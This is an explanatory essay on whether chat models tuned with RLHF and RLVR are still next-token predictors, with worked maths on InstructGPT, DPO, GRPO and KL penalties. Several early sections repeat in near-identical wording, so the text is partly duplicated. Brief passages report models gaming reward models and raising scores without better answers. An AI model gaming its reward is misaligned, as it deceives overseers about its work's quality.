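# Are chat models tuned with human feedback still "just next-token predictors"?

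## What does "just a next-token predictor" mean, and who says it no longer fits?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and skeptics often call them "autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" or "just next-token predictors". They mean that a system that only guesses the next word cannot be doing anything like thinking. A common counterclaim is that the phrase describes an older sort of model. Companies now tune their chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards whole answers that people are likely to prefer. People who make the counterclaim say this tuning means a chat model is no longer a next-token predictor.

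Whether it is right depends a good deal on what "predictor" means, and that takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### How a model produces text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together are its output distribution. USC's *Token Prediction Exercise 2* (2026) shows students a ranked list of candidates, several of them reasonable. A separate step then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The technical word for this process is "autoregressive", as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

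In *模型明明答對了，我們為什麼還不相信它會推理？*, tingerwu (2026), a contributor to a Taiwanese programmers' site, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the words "The answer to 2 + 3 is". The model received these as nine tokens, some of them just spaces. To make the run repeatable, tingerwu always took the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The first four were a space (63% probability), "5" (56%), a full stop (38%) and "What" (13%). The full output was "5. What is the answer to 2 +", which is the correct answer followed by the start of another sum.

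That is odd behaviour for an assistant but fine for a base model, which has been through pretraining only. In pretraining, developers feed the model existing text and measure the probability *p* it gave to the actual next token. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to raise *p*, which lowers the loss, −log *p*. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, about 0.58 if it gave that token 56%, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Developers repeat this across trillions of tokens. Nothing in the procedure specifically trains the model to stop once it has answered a question.

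The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the model gave the four-token sequence above a probability of a little under 2%. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be factored this way. A program that writes one token at a time could therefore, in principle, produce any texts in any proportions, so we can rule out very little about its output just from knowing that it writes this way.

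### Three senses of "predictor"

People who argue over the phrase tend to slide between three meanings:

- **Emission:** the model emits one token at a time.
- **Training:** its developers trained it to match the next token of existing text.
- **Forecast:** its probabilities estimate what text would come next. If it gives "5" a probability of 56%, then about 56% of texts that begin this way should go on with "5".

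All three senses fit a base model, at least roughly, so for years nobody had much reason to distinguish them. But a system can fit some of these senses but not others. A program that prints the digits of pi one by one is a predictor only in the emission sense. A model trained badly on text is a predictor in the training sense, but its forecasts are poor.

The word "just" adds the claim that the description leaves out nothing important. Someone can accept "next-token predictor" in all three senses and still reject that claim.

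### The case that the phrase is out of date

Tyler Austin Harper set off the recent round of this debate with his June 2025 *Atlantic* essay, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. In a passage that the blog post *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain* reproduces, he wrote that language models produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. *A.I. Isn't People*, published in the newsletter Today in Tabs in 2026, went further and argued that the leading companies' models differ from a 200-line teaching program only in scale and efficiency. The counterclaim is that tuning changes what developers reward, which no increase in scale does.

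The journalist Kelsey Piper answered Harper early in 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. To show readers a real base model, she installed GPT-2, from 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented politician who resigned under fire and entered Congress in 1887. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated it as more text to continue and produced a muddled passage about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Current assistants answer the question, in verse if asked. Piper explains that next-token training is only the first step. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and after that use reinforcement learning to favour answers that are accurate, please the user and do not embarrass the company.

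Piper's comparison is a poor test of what tuning does. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, but this small model from 2019 also differs from a 2026 assistant in size and training data as well as tuning. Lambert offers better evidence by showing that Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), also continues text where an assistant would answer. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment, which UT Austin's *How Models Are Made* summarises, human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That preference was for helpfulness on one set of prompts, not general ability. Still, the evidence is enough to say that Piper is right about tuning, because it shows that size alone does not turn a text-continuer into an assistant.

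A harder question for Piper's case is which kind of tuning produced the behavior she describes. Most of her examples are about following instructions, and models acquire much of that skill through instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. As Dalvi (2025) points out in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's side of the conversation, but the model is still learning to match the next token. Instruction tuning can also use little text. FLAN, an early example, used about 250 million tokens of instruction data, or one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used in pretraining. So a model could pass Piper's test on the president of 1880 and remain a next-token predictor in the training sense, with example conversations as the text it learned to match.

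Piper also observes that chat models will write surprising text on request, and asks how a machine that predicts likely tokens could do that. This argument seems weak to me as stated, because a good forecaster should expect surprising text after a request for it.

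## What does "just a next-token predictor" mean, and who says it no longer fits?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to text. People who are unimpressed by these assistants often call them "autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" or "just next-token predictors". They argue that a system that only guesses the next word cannot be doing anything like thinking. A common answer, called the counterclaim here, is that the phrase describes an older sort of model. Companies now tune their chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards whole answers that people are likely to prefer. According to the counterclaim, a chat model tuned this way is no longer a next-token predictor.

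Whether it is right depends a good deal on what "predictor" means, and that takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### How a model produces text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together are its output distribution. USC's *Token Prediction Exercise 2* (2026) shows students a ranked list of candidate tokens, several of them reasonable. A separate step then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Generating text this way is called "autoregressive", a term Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

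In *模型明明答對了，我們為什麼還不相信它會推理？*, tingerwu (2026), a contributor to a Taiwanese programmers' site, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the words "The answer to 2 + 3 is" to continue. The model receives these words as nine tokens, some of which are just spaces. To keep the run repeatable, tingerwu always took the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The first four tokens chosen were a space (63%), "5" (56%), a full stop (38%) and "What" (13%). The full output was "5. What is the answer to 2 +", which is the correct answer followed by the start of another question.

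That behaviour is odd for an assistant but fine for a base model, which has only been pretrained. In pretraining, developers feed the model existing text and measure the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to raise *p*, which reduces the loss, −log *p*. The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 100%, about 0.58 if it gave 56%, and 2.3 if it gave 10%. Developers repeat this across trillions of tokens. Nothing in the procedure teaches the model to stop once it has answered a question.

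The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the model gave the four-token sequence above a probability of a little under 2%. Any distribution over whole texts can be broken into steps this way. A program that writes one token at a time could therefore, in principle, produce any texts in any proportions, so knowing that it writes this way rules out very little.

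### Three senses of "predictor"

People who argue over the phrase tend to slide between three meanings:

- The emission sense: the model emits one token at a time.
- The training sense: its developers trained it to match the next token of existing text.
- The forecast sense: its probabilities estimate what text would come next. If it gives "5" a probability of 56%, then about 56% of texts that begin this way should go on with "5".

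All three senses fit a base model, at least roughly, so there was little reason to separate them when base models were all anyone had. But a system can fit one sense and not another. A program that prints the digits of pi one by one is a predictor only in the emission sense. A model trained badly on text is a predictor in the training sense, but its forecasts are poor.

The word "just" adds the claim that the description leaves out nothing important. Someone can accept "next-token predictor" in all three senses and still reject that claim.

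### The case that the phrase is out of date

Tyler Austin Harper made a much-disputed version of the "just a next-token predictor" argument in his June 2025 *Atlantic* essay, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. He wrote that language models produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and not by thinking (quoted in the blog post *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain*). Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* went further in 2026, arguing that the big companies' models differ from a 200-line program only in scale and efficiency. People who say the label no longer fits reject this because tuning changes what developers reward, which is not a matter of scale.

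The journalist Kelsey Piper answered Harper early in 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. To show readers how a base model behaves, she installed the 2019 model GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented politician who resigned under fire and entered Congress in 1887. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated it as more text to continue and produced a muddle about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Current assistants answer the question and attempt the verse. According to Piper, next-token training is only the first step. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and after that use reinforcement learning to favour answers that are accurate, satisfy the user and do not embarrass the company.

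Piper's comparison of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a 2026 assistant is a poor test of what tuning does, because the two differ in size and training data as well as tuning. Piper also admits that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. Two other examples are better evidence. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), also continuing text where an assistant would answer. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment, which UT Austin's *How Models Are Made* summarises, human raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They judged helpfulness on one set of prompts, not general ability, but the result supports Piper's point that tuning matters apart from size.

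A harder question for Piper's argument is which kind of tuning produced the behavior she describes. Most of her examples are about following instructions, and models learn much of that skill through instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. As Dalvi (2025) points out in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, developers usually calculate this loss only on the assistant's side of the conversation, but the model is still learning to match the next token. The amount of text is also small. FLAN, an early example, used about 250 million tokens of instruction data after 2.49 trillion in pretraining, or about one part in ten thousand. So a model could learn to answer Piper's question about 1880 from example conversations and still be a next-token predictor in the training sense.

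Piper also observes that chat models will write surprising text on request, and asks how a machine that predicts likely tokens could do that. This argument is weak, because surprising text is likely to follow a request for it. In another argument, she describes Claude editing a video game's code for her while she did her job. That is evidence against "just" if the word means that the systems can do little of use, but it does not bear on whether they are predictors.

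Dalvi makes the argument from training more carefully, by going through the loss at each stage. Pretraining and instruction tuning use the same loss. RLHF has a different objective, whose main term is the score of a complete answer. Dalvi concedes that OpenAI's published version also includes a term for ordinary next-token prediction, and that another term, which keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities, is arguably an indirect form of prediction. Dalvi still concludes from the reward term that models are "literally not trained to just predict the next token". That conclusion is correct as a claim about training. Dalvi then goes further and describes tuned models as agents whose actions are tokens, just as the chess program AlphaZero's actions are moves. This description is legitimate, but it does not follow necessarily from the loss function.

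Commenters on the forum LessWrong had already said in 2023 that ChatGPT was not doing only next-token prediction. One of them used invented numbers to explain how a score for a whole answer can change its first word. Suppose a base model would open a story with "Once" 10% of the time and with "Happy" 5% of the time. The stories that open with "Once" are generic and score well, while those that open with "Happy" are poor imitations of Tolstoy and score badly. Over many rounds, training might push "Once" to 90% and "Happy" down to 1%. The new probabilities earn more reward, but they are less accurate forecasts of how stories begin, because existing stories haven't changed. Another commenter concluded that a tuned model's numbers measure how good a continuation is, not how probable. This is an objection to the forecast sense of "next-token predictor", which the later essays mostly don't challenge.

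Newer versions of the counterclaim rely less on human feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the model trained to score answers. In the version described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns zero. McGoldrick's essay *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares RLVR with pretraining by writing each as a short loop of code. Both loops make certain tokens more likely. Pretraining favours the token that came next in an existing text. In RLVR, there is a correct result but no correct next token to predict. The model generates its own attempts at a task, and training favours the tokens in attempts that earned a high reward.

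McGoldrick concedes that the phrase "isn't wrong", only incomplete, and uses chess to show what it misses. One system learns from a database of grandmaster games to predict which move a grandmaster would play. An idealised engine has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. It would be strange to call the engine a next-move predictor. The contrast is clear, and the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) found the essay convincing, but the comparison favours McGoldrick's argument. The engine uses no human games, whereas a chat model starts out as a predictor of human text and keeps the same network throughout. A closer match would be a program that first learned to predict expert moves and then improved by playing, and it is much less obvious whether to keep calling that program a predictor.

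McGoldrick puts little weight on RLHF, describing it as moving a model from imitating its data as a whole towards "simulating a helpful assistant". Such simulation is close to prediction. Anyone who relies on McGoldrick is therefore defending a claim about RLVR, and the familiar claim about human feedback needs its own support.

The blogger Boris the Brave draws no such line in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, posted in May 2026 and also on LessWrong. The post argues that reinforcement learning of either kind scores whole responses, so the trained model makes choices that lead to good outcomes, and there is "no meaningful sense" in which it tries to predict a particular token. It compares the model to a driver, who can only take one turn at a time, though knowing this reveals little about the route. The analogy answers the emission sense of the phrase quite well. The rest of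 the argument shows that the word "choice" fits what training rewards, but not that the resulting probabilities have lost their connection with text, which would have to be measured. One reader replied that people who use the phrase may accept that reinforcement learning exists and mean that the models' uneven abilities still follow the available training data.

Researchers' posts on X support the counterclaim less than one might expect. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that the reward model in RLHF, the learned model that scores answers, is "just a vibe check". He complained that it measures what looks good to people, not whether the answer solves the problem, and that the chat model soon learns to game it, so developers cannot run RLHF for long. He wrote this before RLVR became a standard part of training,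 so it should not count against RLVR. A month later, in a post that Willison (2024) also quotes, Karpathy described language models as a general technology for "statistical modeling of token streams", where the tokens could also be image patches or "action choices". On that description the tokens may be text or moves, and the emission sense covers both.

### A different rebuttal: prediction is enough

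Another reply to "just a next-token predictor" often appears beside the counterclaim, sometimes in the same essay. People who make it accept that the models predict, but argue that predicting well takes rich internal processing. This reply doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so if it is right, the sceptic's inference already fails for a base model. Its failure would not weaken the separate argument about reward.

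An early piece of evidence came from a model trained to predict the next character of written reviews. The researcher Alec Radford found that it had learned to track whether a review was angry or happy, because this improved its predictions, according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. Boris the Brave applies the same reasoning to pretraining. To continue "Nine plus nine makes", a model has to compute the sum, and to name the murderer at the end of a detective novel, it would have to follow the clues. The post also cites work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which found that a model prepared a rhyme before it reached the end of the line.

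In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander replies to Piper's commenters, who had objected that tuning only shifts the predictions of a machine that is still a predictor. He does not dispute their point about tuning, but says they confuse levels, because next-token prediction is the process that shaped the model, not a description of what goes on inside it. He compares this to human beings. Evolution shaped them for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. One level down, according to a theory neuroscientists call predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, but the person is not thinking about that either.

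His example is deciding where to break a line of text, a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks its position in the line using helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating those curves. This mechanism would be hard to guess from the training objective.

The argument rebuts anyone who infers "cannot be thinking" directly from "trained to predict", but it does less to establish what happens inside a model. Alexander says that the processing at the middle level, above the helices, looks like "good, normal thinking". He bases this mainly on the parallel with the brain, but predictive coding is itself a theory and, by his own account, a close but inexact match. The line-break finding shows an unexpected mechanism in one narrow task. A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask for similar evidence about arithmetic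 or argument before calling the process thought.

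## What does each training stage optimise?

According to the counterclaim, the training objective changes somewhere between the base model and the chat assistant. Developers have published enough about their methods to check where. The usual reference point is OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from GPT-3, a base model, and added instruction tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning because, they wrote, predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

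### Instruction tuning: the same loss on different text

Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss, −log *p* for the true next token, and applies it to example answers. If the prompt is *x* and the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

> −[ log *P*(*y*₁ given *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ given *x*, *y*₁) + log *P*(*y*₃ given *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + … ]

Each term is the pretraining loss for one token of the answer. Lambert notes that only the text and some settings, such as the learning rate, differ from pretraining. For InstructGPT, the new text consisted of about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired contractors.

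The loss at this stage was pure next-token prediction, but OpenAI no longer used prediction to decide which model was best. Ouyang and colleagues went through the examples 16 times, although after the first pass the model was getting worse at predicting example answers outside its training set. They continued because more passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, and they picked the final version by its reward-model score.

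### Reward models: predicting what people prefer

To build the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. For each pair, the reward model gives the preferred answer a score *r*₁ and the other a score *r*₂, and the loss is

> −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

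So the reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from an instruction-tuned model by removing the layer that produces token probabilities and having the model output a single number instead. When tested on contractors whose rankings had not been used in training, reward models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, which was about 73%.

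Lambert points out that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI rather than humans. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another of its language models. That model compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

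### The InstructGPT objective, term by term

In the last step, the model writes answers and training adjusts it to earn higher scores. Write *P* for the model in training and *Q* for the instruction-tuned model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues maximised

> average of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( *P*(*y* given *x*) / *Q*(*y* given *x*) ) ] + γ × average of log *P*(*z*)

*x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer the model has just written, and *z* is a piece of pretraining text. β and γ are the weights on the second and third terms.

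The first term, *r*(*x*, *y*), is the reward model's score for the whole answer. Nobody supplies a reference answer to match.

The second term is the KL penalty. If the tuned model is eight times as likely as its starting version to write some answer, the penalty for that answer is β × log 8, or about 2.1β. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and without a penalty the tuned model can drift into degenerate or repetitive text that scores well, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 3*. Dalvi's suggestion that this term is an indirect form of next-token prediction is partly right, since it ties the model to a version trained by prediction. But the penalty starts at zero and can only grow from there. It can preserve some of the earlier model's predictions, but it adds no new text for the model to learn to predict.

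The third term is ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss. The term made little difference to which answers people preferred. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions without it, setting γ to zero, and people still clearly preferred those to GPT-3. InstructGPT was therefore still learning to predict text during RLHF, as a sceptic could point out, but that part of the objective was optional, and Lambert's 2026 statement of the standard RLHF objective does not include it.

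Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches a similar goal without a reinforcement-learning loop. It uses the reward model's loss on pairs but replaces each score with β log(*P*/*Q*), so training directly raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of the final performance for far less work. It was the dominant method among open models in 2024. Like instruction tuning, DPO trains on fixed text, but half of the answers are examples of what not to write.

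### RLVR and the recipes of 2025 and 2026

RLVR uses the same algorithms, but the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known result or running tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an unusually clear example, R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no instruction tuning in between. Its reward depended on whether the result was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between set markers, not on the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided reward models in this training because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models in long runs.

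Very little in R1-Zero's objective refers to text prediction. It included a KL penalty, but β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. (Lambert's *Lecture 5* lists R1 among the models trained with no reference model, which doesn't match DeepSeek's own account.) According to the lecture, developers of maths models usually set β to zero, although the penalty is now "creeping back" in long agentic training runs, where it helps with stability. With β at zero and no pretraining term, the objective contains no next-token prediction, and prediction comes in only through the model that training starts from.

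R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek went back and forth between the two kinds of training:

| Stage of R1 | What training rewards | Next-token prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The true next token of existing text | Yes |
| First fine-tuning | The next token of a few thousand example conversations | Yes |
| First reinforcement learning | Correct results, and reasoning that stays in one language | No |
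| Second fine-tuning | The next token of selected answers and other examples | Yes, but partly on text chosen by its score |
| Second reinforcement learning | Correct results on reasoning tasks, reward-model scores on general requests | No |

The second fine-tuning stage is hard to classify by its loss. It includes rejection sampling, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 1* as generating many answers, keeping the ones that score best and fine-tuning on those. The loss is the same as in instruction tuning, but the model is learning to match its own best-scoring answers, so the procedure as a whole favours answers that score well.

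In the second reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek used reward-model scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on these scores led the model to raise them without improving its answers. Training on correctness checks can continue for much longer. Lambert reports that the open model Olmo 3.1 was trained with reinforcement learning for about 28 days on 224 GPUs and was still improving when its developers stopped.

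By the end of 2025, training with RLVR was standard. Raschka (2025) wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that reasoning models trained with RLVR had essentially dominated the year's development. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, said RLVR had "gobbled up the compute" that companies originally meant for pretraining. But RLVR has not displaced RLHF. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF. Lambert says the two are rarely cleanly separated in practice, because developers mix several kinds of reward. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, with instruction tuning, RLVR and RLHF.

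### A worked example with four answers

To see what one of these updates does to individual tokens, suppose the model is given a question from Lambert's lectures: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? It writes four answers, and only one ends in the correct total, 77, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts each reward into a weight by comparing it with the rest of the group. It subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

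- The mean is 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4], or about 0.433.
- The correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73.
- Each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

This is the standard deviation as Lambert defines it in *Lecture 4*. The lecture's sample code uses a slightly different version, which would give +1.5 and −0.5.

GRPO then applies the weight to every token of the answer. In the correct answer, the filler words get +1.73 along with the arithmetic, and so does any mistake that the model made and then fixed. A wrong answer may contain seven correct additions and one mistake, and every token in it gets −0.58. This method is crude, but over many thousands of answers, the tokens that help should appear more often in the correct ones. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the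 model has nothing to learn from them. A correct answer gets a larger weight when it is rarer. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, a single correct answer would get +3.87 and each of the others −0.26.

For each token, the update to the model's parameters is proportional to

> weight × gradient of log *P*(token given the text so far)

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that token more likely. Pretraining uses the same expression with the weight fixed at 1. (PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, and GRPO also limit how far one batch of answers can push a token's probability.)

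A short calculation shows how a score for a whole answer becomes a sum over tokens. Developers train the model to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of *P*(*y*) × *R*(*y*), where *R* is the reward. The gradient of *P*(*y*) equals *P*(*y*) times the gradient of log *P*(*y*), so developers can estimate the gradient of the average reward by sampling answers from the model and averaging *R*(*y*) × the gradient of log *P*(*y*). Log *P*(*y*) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This estimate doesn't require differentiating the reward, so a right-or-wrong check is enough.

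This is why McGoldrick's two loops of code look so alike. The main differences are that tuning with human feedback uses text the model itself wrote and that the weight can be negative. Pretraining lowers a token's probability only as a side effect of raising another's, whereas a negative weight directly lowers the probability of what the model wrote, without specifying what should replace it.

### Is it really reinforcement learning?

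Some researchers doubt that these stages count as reinforcement learning. If they hardly do, perhaps not much has changed since pretraining, which could seem to support the view that chat models are still just next-token predictors.

Karpathy made the best-known version of this complaint in his "vibe check" post of August 2024, which opens by calling RLHF "just barely RL". He compared it with the training of AlphaGo, the Go program that surpassed the best human players by training on games it played, with winning as the reward. To train AlphaGo by RLHF, he wrote, you would show people pairs of board positions, ask which they liked better, collect perhaps 100,000 comparisons and train a reward model to imitate their taste. He thought this would work much less well, because a position can look good and still be losing. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may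 be holding back LLM* also reports this point. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain. He questioned whether anyone could give an objective reward for a joke or a summary of an article.

His view of the field had changed by December 2025, when he described RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). RLVR answers the complaint for maths and code but not for jokes and summaries, and DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests.

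But Karpathy was objecting to the quality of the reward. Raters' approval may be a poor substitute for winning at Go, but optimising for it is still different from predicting the next token of an existing text. Dalvi notes that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, denies that RLHF is reinforcement learning at all, and gives much the same reply, that the objective differs from next-token prediction whatever people call it.

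In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) raise a more technical objection that also applies to RLVR. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of an environment, and the learner has to work out which of its actions deserve credit for a later reward. In the usual set-up for language models, the state is only the text so far, an action just adds a token to it, and every token gets equal credit. They show that with this set-up, and without the KL penalty and the limits on step size, GRPO only raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, which they call "outcome-driven supervised learning".

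They tested the idea on two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They compared GRPO with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own answers, using a fixed positive weight for correct answers and a fixed negative weight for wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 0.6% to about 65% for the smaller model and from 22.7% to about 85% for the larger, with almost no difference between the methods. Results varied more on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, but the two methods still performed about equally well. The tests covered only small models, two arithmetic tasks and two random seeds, so the result may not hold for the long training runs of large models. However, the algebra doesn't depend on model size, and it fits the worked example above.

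Samineni and colleagues also found an apparently unintended incentive in GRPO to make wrong answers longer. The version they studied divides each answer's weight by its length, so longer wrong answers are penalised less per token. In the example above, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. In the smaller experiment on Countdown, the growth in answer length came mainly from incorrect answers, whereas DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's growing answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer. Some later recipes average over all the tokens in a batch to remove this bias.

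Their case against the name is reasonable, but "supervised learning" doesn't fit well either, because it usually means learning from examples that someone has supplied. In their alternative method, the model writes the examples, a checker marks them, and the updated model writes new answers for the next round. Lambert's textbook calls updating a model based on whether its answer was correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning".

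Either way, the target differs from pretraining's. If 56% of existing texts continue "The answer to 2 + 3 is" with "5", the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives "5" a probability of 56%. If "5" instead earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and there is no KL penalty, the average reward is highest at a probability of 100%, however often other continuations appear in real text. Samineni and colleagues' version of the training also pushes the probability of "5" up, because it favours only the answers that the checker accepts.

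## Is a tuned model still predicting something?

Many people accept that RLHF and RLVR reward something other than matching the next token, but still call a tuned model a predictor. Their arguments range from a point about output format to a mathematical proof.

### The output is still a distribution over tokens

The simplest argument that a tuned model is still predicting appears in the first reader comment under Piper's essay in The Argument. The commenter writes that language models "in all stages of production" are next-token predictors, and that fine-tuning "shifts the distribution of predictions". Programmers often make the same point online, and they are right that tuning leaves the output format unchanged. People in machine learning routinely call any output in this format a "prediction", whatever the model's training rewarded.

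But the two chess systems in McGoldrick's comparison could also share an output format. Suppose each gives a knight move 70%. The system that imitates grandmasters is forecasting how often they play that move, which anyone can check by counting. The system that plays to win is using the number as part of a policy, and will play the move 70% of the time. Records of grandmaster games can't show this second number to be wrong, and only the program's results can show that it was a bad choice.

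In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built chess programs that are a closer match for a chat model. They pretrained language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles whose answers were checked automatically. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been "nearly absent". The format was the same throughout, but on the hard puzzles the final probabilities were no longer close to those the model had learned by imitation. Prediction still mattered a good deal, since a model's pretraining loss was a good guide to how well it played after reinforcement learning.

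"Predict" can also mean predicting events in the world rather than text. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone asks a model to call the next toss. If the model answers "heads" 70% of the time, it matches the coin but is right on only 58% of tosses (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always answers "heads", it is right on 70%, which is as well as anyone could do, but its 100% probability for "heads" is useless as an estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) calls aiming for the correct answer "response prediction", and notes that ordinary next-token training can also produce it when the example answers are themselves predictions. *Express Your Doubts*, a 2026 position paper, argues that different training stages and uses call for conflicting output distributions, and that people should not treat token probabilities as probabilities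 of events in the world.

### Tuning as a Bayesian update

The KL penalty provides a much stronger argument. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, proved that RLHF with this penalty approximates a Bayesian update of the model that training started from. A Bayesian update reweights the starting probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits new evidence. Here the original model supplies the starting probabilities and the reward serves as the evidence.

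Keep *P* for the model in training and *Q* for the model it started as, and write *T* for the ideal tuned model. Then

> *T*(*y* given *x*) = *Q*(*y* given *x*) × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β ) / *Z*

where *r* and β are the reward and the penalty's weight, as before, and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Original × exp(reward) | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
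|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, *Z* is the sum of the fourth column, about 2.154. C has the highest reward, but B is the most probable answer because it started out three times as probable as C, and one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by only about 2.7. Halving β raises that factor to 7.4, which makes C the most probable answer.

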